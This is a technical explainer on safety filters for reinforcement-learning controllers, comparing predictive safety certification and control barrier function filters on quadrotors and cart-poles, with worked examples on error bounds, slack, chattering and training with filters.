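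The relevant measure of a planning horizon is the time it covers. At 25 Hz, ten steps last 0.4 s, and the same +2 action passes with a planned stop near 0.91 m. The peak is higher than at 50 Hz because the drone must follow the proposed action for twice as long before the backup plan can begin. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' 2024 experiments used a horizon of 20 steps at 50 Hz in simulation and 10 steps at 25 Hz on the real drone, both 0.4 s. Their 2023 cart-pole filter planned 20 steps at 15 Hz, or 1.3 s.

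A higher control rate leaves the solver less time per step, and at 50 Hz it has only 20 ms. A simulation can wait for a slow solver, but a real robot keeps applying the old action for another step if the solution is late. Solve times are therefore worth logging in simulation before moving to a real robot.

### The bound on the model error

The margins depend on how wrong the nominal model can be after one step. Both studies by the Toronto group measured this by comparing predicted states with actual ones and taking the largest difference:

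$$w_{\max} = \max_k \|\mathbf{x}_{k+1} - \mathbf{z}_{1|k}\|_2.$$

Small one-step errors can add up. Suppose the quadrotor under the ceiling brakes at 4.5 m/s² instead of the 5 m/s² in the nominal model. After one step, its speed is off by only 0.01 m/s. But if it is climbing at 1.65 m/s and starts braking at the last moment the nominal model allows, it overshoots the ceiling by 3 cm.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues obtained their bound of 0.0205 for the simulated 3D quadrotor by applying random actions in random states. On the real drone, the largest error was 0.1267, but because there were many outliers, they instead used the mean error plus three standard deviations, 0.0515. They also had a practical reason to avoid the maximum. If all of the error were in position and nothing corrected it, ten steps at 0.1267 could add up to 1.27 m, and the position limits were only ±0.95 m. Feedback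 makes the margin needed much smaller than this sum, but using the maximum, which is 2.5 times the bound they chose, would still have made the filter far more cautious.

However, the proof requires every error to stay within the bound, and some errors in the group's own data exceeded 0.0515, so the hard guarantee no longer applies to the real flights. A probabilistic guarantee would depend on how the errors are distributed. If they were independent and normally distributed, about one step in 740 would exceed the mean plus three standard deviations, and all 375 steps of a flight would stay within the bound on about 60% of flights. For other distributions, the share of steps above the bound can be as high as 10%, and many outliers suggest heavier tails than a normal distribution has. An error above the bound does not necessarily cause a violation, since the drone may be far from any limit at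 the time. The smaller bound may well be a sensible engineering choice, but the evidence for safety then comes from the test flights rather than the theorem.

The group identified the linear model for the real drone from flights without a filter. A filter adds abrupt corrections that those flights may not contain, so the model's prediction errors could be larger when the filter is on. A simple check is to record the one-step prediction error during the filter-on runs and report how often it exceeds the bound.

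A bound can also be too large. In the 2023 flights, with a bound of 0.0449 and a strict speed limit, the filtered drone stayed well away from the position limits. This margin reduces violations, but the filter also makes corrections that would be unnecessary with a more accurate model.

### When the solver finds no plan

*Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024) gives two reasons why a predictive filter can fail to find a plan. The system may start in a state from which no plan exists, or an unmodelled disturbance may push it into such a state. A poor terminal set can also leave the filter without a plan. The software must still send some action to the robot, and the choice of action can determine how many violations are counted.

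When Wabersich and Zeilinger's linear filter can't find a new plan, it follows the last valid one, using feedback to stay close to it. If that plan ends before a new one is found, the terminal controller takes over. Their nonlinear filter instead solves the problem again with a horizon one step shorter at each failure, which works because the rest of the old plan is still a solution. With either fallback, the terminal set need not satisfy the stricter condition for recursive feasibility, as long as some controller keeps the system within the constraints once it reaches the set.

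Neither method helps if there was never a valid plan. In the ceiling example with a horizon of 10, the first search fails. If the software then passes the policy's action through, and the policy keeps proposing +2, the drone goes through the ceiling on the twelfth step. The environment would then record violations in a filter-on run even though the filter never certified an action. Before running even the shipped cart-pole demonstration with its PPO policy, a user should check in the code what happens after a failed solve and make sure every failure is logged.

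The terminal controller and its set are often the weakest part of the design, because for most nonlinear systems nobody can compute the largest valid set exactly. In the 2024 study, the terminal controller was a hand-tuned linear quadratic regulator, and the terminal set was derived from that controller and the error bound. A small terminal set is safe but hard to reach within the horizon. For linear systems, Wabersich and Zeilinger enlarge the set during operation by adding states from earlier successful plans. *Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control* (2025) builds on a method that moves the safe-set requirement along the horizon instead of keeping it at the last step, and solves several planning problems in parallel to improve the chance of finding a safe plan.

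Logs can usually separate the possible causes of trouble:

| What the logs show | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Corrections or failed solves far from every limit, mostly at high speed | The horizon covers too little time |
| Failed solves near a limit, just after successful ones | The real model error exceeds the bound |
| The system always stops well short of its limits | The error bound is too large |
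| Failed solves even when the nominal model replaces the simulator | The terminal set is invalid, or the solver misses existing plans |

The last test is worth running first because it replaces PyBullet with the nominal model, which removes model error. Recursive feasibility then rules out any failure after the first successful solve.

### Softened constraints

Softening the constraints is another way to avoid failed solves. The filter adds a slack variable $\xi_i \ge 0$ for each planned step and solves

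$$\min \; \|\mathbf{u}_{\text{uncert},k} - \mathbf{u}_{0|k}\|^2 + \sum_i \left(\lambda_1 \xi_i + \lambda_2 \xi_i^2\right) \quad \text{with} \quad c(\mathbf{z}_{i|k}) \le -\epsilon_i + \xi_i.$$

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used linear and quadratic penalties like these. They report that softening the constraints improved the simulation results and made the real flights possible, but also allowed the few violations that occurred during training.

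Adding slack removes the hard guarantee, because the solver then minimizes the squared correction plus a penalty for exceeding a limit. Suppose the quadrotor is climbing at 1.65 m/s and has just enough room to stop below the ceiling. The policy proposes +2 m/s² and a hard filter would apply −5 m/s², a correction of 7 that gives an objective of 49. Let the penalty be 10,000 times the square of the overshoot in metres, applied once at the highest point of the plan. The plan with the lowest objective, about 15, barely brakes at this step (about −0.2 m/s²) and overshoots the ceiling by 3 cm. The solver returns this plan even though a safe one exists, because the safe plan's objective is higher.

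A linear penalty can prevent this if it is steep enough. In the same example, with a penalty weight above roughly 2,200 per metre, any avoidable overshoot adds more to the objective than it saves by reducing the correction. A purely quadratic penalty never fully prevents it, because its slope is zero at the limit and a tiny violation adds almost nothing to the objective. A paper that reports softened constraints should therefore state the penalty weights. Logging the slack also helps, though a positive value does not necessarily mean a violation, because the plan may have used up only part of the margin $\epsilon_i$.

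Adding slack to the state constraints cannot fix every failed solve. With a horizon of 10, the drone in the example cannot come to rest in time, however high it is allowed to fly, so the terminal condition would also need slack.

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, avoid the trade-off by solving two problems in turn. The first ignores the policy and finds the smallest slack that makes a plan possible. The second keeps that slack fixed and minimises the correction. When a plan exists that needs no slack, the result is the same as with a hard filter. But if the system is outside the region where such plans exist, solving these two problems doesn't guarantee that it returns, because the total slack may stay the same from one step to the next. They therefore add margins that grow along the horizon and a control barrier function at its end, and prove that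 the system then converges back to the safe region, provided it is not too far away.

The filter also doesn't have to soften every constraint. In *Priority-driven Constraints Softening in Safe MPC for Perturbed Systems*, Quan, Jeddi and colleagues (2025) soften only the constraints that the designer has marked as adjustable, so that the others still hold under disturbances. For an indoor drone, one might soften the speed limit but keep the wall constraints hard.

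### Chattering and the multi-step filter

A filter can prevent every violation and still make the system oscillate, which is called chattering. If a policy keeps steering towards a limit, the filter pushes the system back, the policy's next proposal is safe and passes, and the system returns to the limit. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues (2023) point out that chattering can also undermine the safety guarantee, because rapid input changes may produce model errors that never occurred while the designers were measuring the error bound.

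The cause is the cost function, which counts only the current correction. In the ceiling example with a horizon of 20, if the policy proposes +2 at every step, the filter passes the first three actions, trims the fourth to about 1.7, and has to replace the fifth with −5. It does not intervene earlier because that would mean correcting an action that did not yet need correction.

The multi-step filter adds up the corrections over the next $M$ steps:

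$$\sum_{j=0}^{M-1} w(j)\,\|\pi(\mathbf{z}_{j|k}) - \mathbf{u}_{j|k}\|^2.$$

The filter estimates what the policy will propose by simulating the policy on the nominal model for $M$ steps. This works for a neural network but not for a human pilot, whom the filter cannot query in advance. The constraints do not change, so the proof of recursive feasibility still holds. The group used weights $w(j) = 0.85^j$. With these weights and $M = 10$, the filter in the ceiling example would reduce the first +2 to about zero and avoid the sudden braking later.

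The group tested this on a real Crazyflie 2.0, a small quadrotor. A linear quadratic regulator followed a sine wave with an amplitude of 1.5 m, while the position limits were ±0.75 m. With the one-step filter the drone oscillated near the limits by 16.3 cm from peak to peak on average, and with $M = 10$ by 3.6 cm. The other results are averages over five flights of 497 steps:

| Filter | Norm of the input's rate of change (m/s) | Largest correction (m) | Corrected steps |
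|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.59 | – | – |
| One-step | 30.26 | 0.46 | 76 |
| Multi-step, $M = 2$ | 23.21 | 0.45 | 81 |
| Multi-step, $M = 5$ | 13.69 | 0.42 | 175 |
| Multi-step, $M = 10$ | 6.18 | 0.30 | 194 |
| One-step with a penalty on input changes | 15.86 | 0.44 | 299 |

The inputs are position commands, hence the units. With $M = 10$ the rate of change fell by 80%, but the filter corrected 2.5 times as many steps. Every row used the same controller, so the number of corrected steps is a poor measure of how unsafe a controller is unless $M$ is held fixed.

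The last row shows an older remedy, which penalises fast input changes directly. It reduces chattering but also alters safe actions. In a simulated test with a fast but safe reference path, the filter with this penalty pulled the cart-pole well off the path, while the one-step and multi-step filters did not interfere.

On the simulated cart-pole, multi-step filtering cut the input's rate of change by up to 73% and the largest correction by up to 52%. Solving took about 7% longer with $M = 2$, 22% longer with $M = 5$ and 60% longer with $M = 10$. The group's 2024 study used $M = 1$ for training and $M = 2$ for evaluation, so the filter differed slightly between the two.

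The group kept a cart-pole starting state only if the unfiltered controller violated the constraints at least five times from it and the one-step filter could prevent every violation. This selection guaranteed zero violations with the one-step filter, so only the multi-step filters' zero violations were an experimental result.

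## Setting up a control barrier function filter

An MPSC filter searches for a safe plan at every step. A control barrier function (CBF) filter moves most of that work to the design stage. The designer looks for a function $h$ of the state that is non-negative only where some controller can keep the system safe.

### The barrier condition and the quadratic program

The safe set consists of all states with $h(\mathbf{x}) \ge 0$. To keep the system inside it, the filter requires

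$$\dot{h} \ge -\gamma h,$$

where $\dot{h}$ is the rate of change of $h$ and $\gamma > 0$ is the decay rate, in units of one over seconds. When $h$ is large it may fall quickly, and at $h = 0$ it may not fall at all. If $h$ always falls as fast as the condition permits, it follows $h(t) = h(0)\,e^{-\gamma t}$, which approaches zero but never crosses it. Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, in *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, a tutorial on several kinds of filter, allow any increasing function of $h$ that passes through zero in place of $\gamma h$.

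In the suite's robots, the input enters the equations of motion linearly: $\dot{\mathbf{x}} = f(\mathbf{x}) + g(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{u}$. The chain rule then gives

$$\dot{h} = \underbrace{\nabla h\, f(\mathbf{x})}_{L_f h} + \underbrace{\nabla h\, g(\mathbf{x})}_{L_g h}\,\mathbf{u}.$$

$L_f h$ is the part of the change that happens whatever the controller does, and $L_g h$ is the effect of the input. CasADi computes both from the nominal model. The certified action is the solution of

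$$\min_{\mathbf{u} \in \mathbb{U}} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|\mathbf{u} - \mathbf{u}_{\text{uncert}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_f h + L_g h\, \mathbf{u} \ge -\gamma h,$$

where $\mathbb{U}$ contains the inputs the motors can deliver. This is a quadratic program, since it has a quadratic objective and linear constraints, and solvers handle such problems quickly and reliably. For a robot with one input the condition is just an upper or lower bound on that input.

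### Why a height limit needs speed in the barrier

In the earlier example, a 1D quadrotor flies under a ceiling at 1 m, with height $z$, climbing speed $v$ and net acceleration $a$ between −5 and +5 m/s². The obvious choice, $h = 1 - z$, doesn't let the filter choose between actions, because thrust changes height only through speed. The rate of change of $h$ is $-v$, which doesn't contain $a$, so the condition becomes $v \le \gamma(1 - z)$ and at any given instant holds for every action or for none. This $h$ has relative degree two, meaning that the input first appears in its second derivative.

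The usual remedy is to subtract the braking distance:

$$h = 1 - z - \frac{v^2}{2 \cdot 5}, \qquad \dot{h} = -v - \frac{v}{5}\,a.$$

Now $h \ge 0$ means that a climbing drone can still stop below the ceiling. While it climbs, the barrier condition limits its acceleration to

$$a \le \frac{5 \gamma h}{v} - 5.$$

The safe set is therefore smaller than the constraint set, which contains every state within the limits. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) draw the same distinction in *The Safety Filter*.

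### How the decay rate changes the corrections

In the ceiling example, the drone is at 0.6 m, climbing at 1.5 m/s, and the policy proposes +2 m/s², so $h = 1 - 0.6 - 0.225 = 0.175$. With a decay rate of 2, the filter allows at most −3.83 m/s² and corrects the action by 5.83 m/s². With a rate of 10, it allows at most +0.83 m/s² and corrects the action by 1.17 m/s². At rates of 12 or more, the action passes unchanged, as it did with the MPSC filter and a horizon of 20.

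The table continues the example for five control steps at 50 Hz. The policy proposes +2 at every step, and the nominal model is exact.

| Filter | Certified accelerations, steps 1 to 5 (m/s²) | Sum of corrections |
|---|---|---|
| MPSC, horizon 20 | 2, 2, 2, 1.7, −5 | 7.3 |
| CBF, rate 20 | 2, 2, 0.6, −1.7, −2.9 | 10.0 |
| CBF, rate 10 | 0.8, −0.4, −1.3, −2.0, −2.5 | 15.3 |
| CBF, rate 2 | −3.8 at every step | 29.0 |

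The corrections differ by a factor of four between rows, even though the policy is the same and the drone stays below the ceiling in every row. The corrections therefore depend on the filter's tuning as well as the policy.

The comparison also depends on the length of the run. If it continues until the drone has nearly stopped, the corrections add up to about 117 with MPSC and 118 with the CBF at rate 10, since both filters have to remove the same speed in about the same time. The CBF spreads the braking over 22 corrected steps, compared with 18 for MPSC, and never reaches the full −5.

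A low decay rate can also make a filter intervene far from the limit. If the policy holds a constant climb of 1.5 m/s, MPSC first intervenes roughly 22 cm below the ceiling. The CBF first intervenes at about 37 cm with a decay rate of 10, and at about 97 cm with a rate of 2. At 97 cm, the environment's constraint function is far below zero, so a reader could not tell from a log of constraint values why the filter acted.

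### Fitting the safe set inside the constraints

According to Yuan and colleagues, the suite's CBF filter can handle constraints as long as the constraint set contains the barrier's safe set. The filter only keeps $h$ non-negative. If a state had $h \ge 0$ but broke a limit, the filter could let the system reach it, and the environment would count a violation in a filter-on run.

Designers often choose an ellipsoid for the safe set because its formula is simple. But if each of the four cart-pole variables has an upper and a lower bound, the largest ellipsoid within those bounds fills only 31% of the allowed volume. If initial states are drawn uniformly within the bounds, 69% of them would then start with $h < 0$, where the condition requires $h$ to rise. The filter may therefore override the policy from the first step, even when no constraint is close.

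A poorly shaped barrier can cause corrections in the wrong direction. The ceiling barrier above contains $v^2$, so it penalises falling as much as climbing. A drone at 0.9 m that is falling at 1.5 m/s has $h = -0.125$, although it is moving away from the ceiling. If the policy proposes an acceleration of −2 m/s², the filter with rate 10 changes it to −0.83 m/s² to make $h$ recover faster. Replacing $v$ with $\max(v, 0)$ in the barrier removes the problem.

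For the cart-pole, the paper by Yuan and colleagues doesn't give the barrier's formula, its decay rate or any slack penalty. The README points to `cbf.py` for the standard filter and `cbf_nn.py` for the neural-network version. Anyone who reports results with either filter should copy these settings from the installed version into their paper. Sampling many states with $h \ge 0$ is an easy way to check the barrier against the constraints: at each state, no constraint function should be positive and the quadratic program should have a solution. This check should be repeated after tightening a constraint in the configuration.

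If a cart-pole barrier covers only the cart's position, the filter does not keep the pole upright. To brake a cart that is moving right, the filter pushes left, which tips the pole to the right. Catching the pole then requires accelerating to the right, towards the limit. Yuan and colleagues accordingly call the cart-pole non-minimum phase, meaning that it may have to move the wrong way first. *When are safety filters safe?* (2025) points out that a CBF filter only keeps $h$ non-negative, so the designer has to analyse the remaining motion separately. A cart-pole barrier should therefore contain all four state variables, or the pole may fall even while $h$ stays non-negative.

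### Input limits and slack

The program has a solution only if the motors can deliver an action that satisfies the condition. For the ceiling barrier, they can do so everywhere in the safe set, because full braking gives $\dot{h} = 0$ while the drone climbs. This holds because the designer included the motor limit of 5 m/s² in the barrier formula.

Other barriers ignore that limit. A higher-order CBF, for example, starts from $h = 1 - z$ and applies the decay condition twice. With the same rate both times, this allows

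$$a \le \gamma^2 (1 - z) - 2\gamma v.$$

At a rate of 10, a drone climbing at 1.5 m/s can get as close as 15 cm to the ceiling and still meet the first of the two conditions. The second condition then requires an acceleration of −15 m/s², but the motors can only reach −5 m/s². The program has no solution if it includes the input limits. If it leaves them out, it returns −15 m/s², which the simulator or the motors clip to −5 m/s². The drone hits the ceiling in both cases because it needs 22.5 cm to stop.

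Even the better barrier leaves no spare braking power, so once $h$ is slightly negative, a climbing drone would have to brake harder than 5 m/s² to satisfy the condition. Designing for 4 m/s², with $h = 1 - z - v^2/8$, leaves some braking power for such cases, but the filter intervenes earlier. In the ceiling example at rate 10, the certified action drops from +0.83 to −0.83.

As in MPSC, a slack variable keeps the program solvable but removes the safety guarantee, according to *CBFConfig*, a documentation page for a different CBF package. Slack here lets $h$ fall faster than the decay rate permits, by $s$ per second, whereas in MPSC it lets the planned path exceed a limit. In the example at rate 2, if the filter minimises the squared correction plus $100 s^2$, it allows −3.25 m/s² instead of −3.83, with $s = 0.175$. The drone is far from a violation, so counting steps with positive slack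 as violations would be wrong.

### A continuous-time condition at sampled steps

The proof that $h$ stays non-negative assumes that the filter updates the action continuously. In the suite, each action lasts for a whole control step, and the filter checks it only at the start. As a rough guide, the decay rate $\gamma$ times the step length should stay well below 1. At 50 Hz, $\gamma = 50$ would let $h$ fall to about zero within a single step.

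The filter also has a less obvious gap where $L_g h$ is zero. The input then has no immediate effect on $h$, so within the safe set every action satisfies the condition and the filter passes the policy's action unchanged. For the ceiling barrier, $L_g h = -v/5$, which is zero when the drone is at rest. The filter therefore lets a drone hovering exactly at 1 m accelerate upwards at +2 m/s². One step later the drone is 0.4 mm past the ceiling, and with rate 10 the condition requires −5.7 m/s², which the motors can't deliver. A violation count without a tolerance would include this overshoot.

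The same gap causes chattering. In the example at rate 10, the drone brakes smoothly for 22 steps until it is about 2 mm below the ceiling. After that, the certified action jumps between +2 and roughly −4.

Brunke, Zhou and colleagues in Schoellig's group also reported the effect in *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2024). They simulated a linear model that they had identified from a real quadrotor, with an ellipsoidal safe set and a policy that always commanded −0.1. Although they ran the filter 1,000 times a second, 20 times as often as in the ceiling example, the filtered input swung between −3.20 and 2.04, and the system left the safe set. A faster control rate alone may therefore not fix the problem.

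They proposed three remedies:

- Add a penalty to the objective that pulls the action towards a known safe controller as $L_g h$ approaches zero. In their simulation this stopped both the chattering and the violations.
- Shift or rotate the safe set so that $L_g h$ vanishes only where the policy is already safe. The designer then has to verify the new barrier.
- Replace the barrier with several simpler ones whose $L_g h$ never vanishes.

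For the ceiling, $h = 1 - z - 0.3v$ would be a barrier of the last kind. Its $L_g h$ is always −0.3, and the motors are strong enough to enforce it at climbing speeds up to 1.5 m/s, provided the drone starts below the ceiling. But at 1.5 m/s it requires 45 cm of clearance, twice the braking distance. *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Incorrect Relative Degree Assumptions* (Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig, 2025) turns the use of several barriers into a design procedure and derives an upper bound on the time between control steps. The paper also notes that inactive filters are common for physical systems with bounded safe sets, so a user of an ellipsoidal barrier should expect the problem and log $L_g h$ along with the corrections.

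### Model error and the neural-network CBF

The filter computes $\dot{h}$ from the nominal model. Suppose the real drone achieves only 90% of the commanded acceleration. In the example at rate 2, the filter commands −3.83 m/s² and predicts that $h$ will fall by 0.35 per second. The drone brakes at only 3.45 m/s², so $h$ falls by 0.465 per second.

The neural-network CBF learns this discrepancy from data. Yuan and colleagues take the method from work that Taylor and others published in 2020 and applied to a Segway. If the input also enters the real system's equations linearly, the error in $\dot{h}$ has the form $p(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{q}(\mathbf{x})^\top \mathbf{u}$. The training data are the differences between the measured change in $h$ and the change the model predicted. A network learns estimates $\hat{p}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{q}}$ from them, and the condition becomes

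$$L_f h + \hat{p}(\mathbf{x}) + \big(L_g h + \hat{\mathbf{q}}(\mathbf{x})^\top\big)\,\mathbf{u} \ge -\gamma h.$$

This is still linear in $\mathbf{u}$, so the filter remains a quadratic program. Learning is also easier than it would be for the robot's whole dynamics, because the network only has to correct one number, $\dot{h}$. In the cart-pole experiments that produced their published violation curves, Yuan and colleagues deliberately started the learned CBF with an overestimated model.

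But a better estimate of $\dot{h}$ doesn't fix the barrier. For the weak drone, the correct values are $p = 0$ and $q = 0.02v$. With these, the filter computes $\dot{h}$ exactly, but at $h = 0$ it requires an acceleration of −5.56 m/s², beyond the limit of −5. The safe set still contains states from which the drone can't stop in time, because its formula assumes braking at 5 m/s². The designer would have to rebuild the barrier with 4.5. The network can also be wrong where it has little data, and such gaps are hard to avoid near the boundary if the data come from cautious runs.

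### CBF or MPSC

A CBF filter solves a small optimisation problem at each step, with one inequality per barrier plus the input limits, while MPSC optimises a whole plan. Wabersich and colleagues used both on the same simulated pendulum, which had to stay within 0.3 rad of upright and below 0.6 rad/s. For six seconds, each filter received a full-torque command that reversed direction every two seconds. Both kept the pendulum within its limits and changed the torque smoothly, but MPSC, with a horizon of 20 steps, needed several orders of magnitude more computation.

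The predictive filter also changed the incoming signal less in total than the CBF did, and its safe set was considerably larger. The CBF parameters that Wabersich and colleagues give imply a safe set covering about 19% of the area inside the limits. No filter could use all of the rest, since the motor can't hold the pendulum still beyond about 0.15 rad. When they cut the predictive filter's horizon to two steps, it changed the signal more than the CBF did. Its advantage therefore comes from the long horizon, and a comparison of the two filters means little without the predictive filter's horizon and the CBF's decay rate.

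The main obstacle to using a CBF is finding a valid barrier. Wabersich and colleagues call this an open research question, especially when the inputs have limits. For the 1D quadrotor, one line of basic physics gives a valid barrier. For the pendulum, they computed the largest possible safe set numerically in about a minute, on a grid of 101 by 201 points. The same approach with 100 points in each of the 3D quadrotor's 12 dimensions would need $10^{24}$ points.

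*Set-Based Control Barrier Functions and Safety Filters* (2025) offers one way around this. It starts from a set in which a controller can keep the system, and defines $h$ by how much that set must be scaled to just contain the current state. The method applies to linear systems with convex constraints, so it covers the 1D quadrotor but not the cart-pole. MPSC can start from a terminal set as small as a single hover state, because its plan extends the safe region outwards from there. For the 3D quadrotor, MPSC is therefore usually more practical than a control barrier function filter, if the computer can solve the plan in time.

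## Training the policy with or without the filter

A safety filter can run during training as well as evaluation. Filtering during training changes the data PPO learns from, so two policies with the same network and task, one trained with the filter and one without, may behave very differently once the filter is off. In a paper released as a preprint in 2024 and published in a journal in January 2025, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested three changes to training: filtering the actions, penalising corrections, and starting episodes only from states that the filter can certify. Users can combine these changes freely and apply them with either CBF or predictive filters.

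### Filtering the actions and storing the right one

With action filtering, the simulator receives the certified action at every training step. PPO stores each step as a state, an action, the next state and a reward, and there are now two candidates for the action. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues store the uncertified one,

$$\big(\mathbf{x}_k,\; \mathbf{u}_{\text{uncert},k},\; \mathbf{x}_{k+1},\; r_k\big),$$

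although the next state and the reward result from the certified action. PPO therefore treats the filter as part of the environment.

The choice matters because PPO makes a stored action more or less likely according to how well the step went, and this calculation assumes that the policy drew the action. Suppose the 1D quadrotor is climbing towards its ceiling. The policy draws accelerations from a normal distribution with mean +2 m/s² and standard deviation 0.5, and the filter substitutes −5. A stored action $u$ shifts the mean $\mu$ in proportion to $(u-\mu)/\sigma^2$. This factor has size 2 for an action one standard deviation from the mean but would be −28 for a stored −5, so one corrected step would have 14 times the effect of a typical one. If the step went worse than expected, the update would push the mean away from −5, towards the ceiling. PPO's limit on the size of an update wouldn't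 correct its direction.

An off-policy algorithm can learn from actions that another controller chose, so it can store either the action the policy proposed or the filtered action that was executed. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* uses the filtered action to train its critic, the network that estimates future reward, because the critic should evaluate the system with the filter running. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stores the unfiltered action for training the policy and the filtered action for training a learned model of the robot. The policy's reward includes a penalty on the difference between the two actions.

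### How a policy can come to depend on the filter

Filtering alone does not reward the policy for proposing safe actions. If the drone is so close to the ceiling that the filter allows only −5 m/s², then proposals of −4, 0 and +5 all lead to the same certified action, next state and reward. PPO therefore cannot learn which proposal was better, and the policy receives no penalty for proposing full thrust when the filter has to brake.

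Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this effect action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. They prove that the true expected return is identical for all unsafe actions that the filter maps to the same safe action, so a perfect critic would give them all the same value. A real critic's errors may leave some useful signal. The data are also skewed, because a filter that picks the nearest safe action makes the learner explore the boundary of the safe actions disproportionately often, according to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

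Policies trained with a filter sometimes depend on it, as Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) found in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They trained 880 agents on a pendulum and two simulated spacecraft-docking tasks, with ten random seeds per setting, and tested them with and without the filter. One of their filters switches to a backup controller whenever the proposed action is unsafe. Pendulum policies trained with PPO and this filter succeeded in every test, whether the filter was on or off. In two-dimensional docking, policies trained through the filter without a penalty succeeded in 92% of tests with the filter on and 34% with it off. Adding a small constant penalty for each intervention changed these rates to 73% and 46%. In three-dimensional docking, policies trained with the penalty succeeded in 89% of tests with the filter on and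 92% with it off.

Whether a policy came to depend on the filter varied with the random seed, so a single training run is weak evidence either way. Hamilton and colleagues also tried storing the executed action instead of the proposed one. In the example they show, those policies also performed worse without the filter.

### Penalising corrections instead of violations

A correction penalty makes unsafe proposals costly again. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues reduce the reward at each step according to the size of the correction $\boldsymbol{\delta}_k$:

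$$r_k^{\alpha} = r_k - \alpha\,\|\boldsymbol{\delta}_k\|^2.$$

The penalty weight $\alpha$ scales the penalty for a correction. Near the ceiling, the proposals −4, 0 and +5 now receive penalties of $\alpha$, $25\alpha$ and $100\alpha$, so PPO can distinguish them. Training can also apply the penalty without filtering, in which case the filter computes the correction but the simulator still receives the policy's own action.

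For comparison, they trained policies without a filter and subtracted a constant $\beta$ at every step that violated a constraint:

$$r_k^{\beta} = r_k - \beta\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{viol},k},$$

where $\mathbf{1}_{\text{viol},k}$ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. This needs no model of the robot, but the penalty comes late. If the falling drone from the earlier example starts braking too late, the violation follows several steps later, and PPO has to work out which earlier action was at fault. A correction penalty applies at the step where the policy made the unsafe proposal, and it grows with the size of the correction. A violation penalty would also do little in filtered training, where violations are rare.

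One drawback of the correction penalty is that the policy learns the filter's limits instead of the environment's. For example, the ten-step MPSC filter caps the drone's climbing speed at 1 m/s, so training with it would penalise faster climbs that violate no constraints. If the resulting policy has few violations with the filter off, some of its caution comes from the filter's short horizon.

Both weights are hard to choose. The figure-eight task gives a rough scale for $\beta$. If the path extends 2 m to either side, a perfect tracker violates the limits in x on about 154 of 250 steps, while staying within them lowers the return by about 15 points. With $\beta = 0.01$, the total penalty for those violations is only 1.5 points, so violating the limits still gives the higher return. The penalty rises to 15.4 points with $\beta = 0.1$, which is close to break-even, and to 154 with $\beta =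 1$. An untrained policy that violates the limits on most steps would then receive a large negative return however well it tracks, which may be why training did not converge for $\beta > 1$.

A large penalty weight $\alpha$ pushes the policy away from the limits, even where flying close to them is safe, because PPO adds random noise to its actions while it learns. If the mean action lies exactly on the boundary of the safe actions and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in that direction, the filter corrects half of the samples, and the average squared correction is 0.005. The penalty is then 0.005 points per step with $\alpha = 1$ and 0.5 points with $\alpha = 100$, while the maximum reward per step is 1. Without this noise, any positive weight should in theory be harmless, because a policy could propose the certified actions itself, follow the same path and avoid the penalty.

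The quadrotor results fit this account. With the filter on, the average return was highest at $\alpha = 1$ (214.1) and fell to 202.4 at $\alpha = 100$. Markgraf and colleagues found a similar pattern with A2C, an on-policy algorithm related to PPO. The best penalty weight they tried clearly helped on a pendulum and a quadrotor that had to stay near a safe equilibrium, but it slightly reduced the return in a navigation task where the shortest path runs right beside obstacles. The figure-eight is more like the navigation task, because its reward also draws the policy to the limits.

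### Starting only from certifiable states

A randomly drawn starting state can satisfy every constraint and still make a violation unavoidable. For example, a drone in a room 1 m high might be able to brake at 5 m/s². If its starting height is uniform between floor and ceiling and its vertical velocity is uniform between −2 and 2 m/s, about 13% of starting states lead to a violation whatever the policy does. In these episodes, a violation penalty lowers PPO's reward for violations that no policy could prevent.

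With safe resetting, the program draws a starting state, runs the filter's optimisation from it, and draws another state if no plan exists. With softened constraints, the solver finds a plan from almost any state, so the check has to use the hard constraints or reject every state that needs slack.

A policy trained with the filter on is not trained in states that the filter cannot certify. This hardly matters if the filter stays on after training. If the filter is turned off, the policy may enter such states without having learned how to leave them.

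### Training violations in the simulated quadrotor

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained PPO to fly the 3D quadrotor in a figure-eight, using five random seeds per setting. In the table, "standard" runs use none of the three changes and "filtered" runs use all three.

| Training | Penalty weight | Training steps with a violation | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 82.8% ± 6.6 | 2.3 ms |
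| Standard | $\beta = 0.01$ | 78.0% ± 5.4 | 2.7 ms |
| Standard | $\beta = 0.1$ | 67.0% ± 4.2 | 2.8 ms |
| Standard | $\beta = 1$ | 74.5% ± 9.9 | 2.8 ms |
| Filtered | $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0.23% ± 0.02 | 14.6 ms |
| Filtered | $\alpha = 1$ | 0.22% ± 0.03 | 11.6 ms |
| Filtered | $\alpha = 10$ | 0.22% ± 0.02 | 13.5 ms |
| Filtered | $\alpha = 100$ | 0.22% ± 0.02 | 12.6 ms |

Increasing $\alpha$ a thousandfold barely changed the violation rate of the filtered runs. Their low rate therefore comes from the filter and does not show that the policies had become safe, since all of them still violated the constraints with the filter off.

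The 82.8% includes the early flights of an untrained network and episodes that began in hopeless states, and the path itself breaks the limits, so this figure doesn't measure the policy alone either. Hamilton and colleagues list unequal starting states among the flaws that make safe training methods look better than they are, and here only the filtered runs had safe resets. But the starting states can't explain most of the gap, because Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also trained every combination of the three changes, and action filtering was the one that brought training violations close to zero, especially with safe resets.

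Early stopping, which ends an episode at the first violation, would have changed the figures as well. If a drone leaves its box after 50 steps of a 250-step episode and never comes back, 200 steps are violations, or 80%. With early stopping, the episode has 51 steps and one violation, or 2%. The group did not use early stopping, because it prevented the unfiltered runs from converging.

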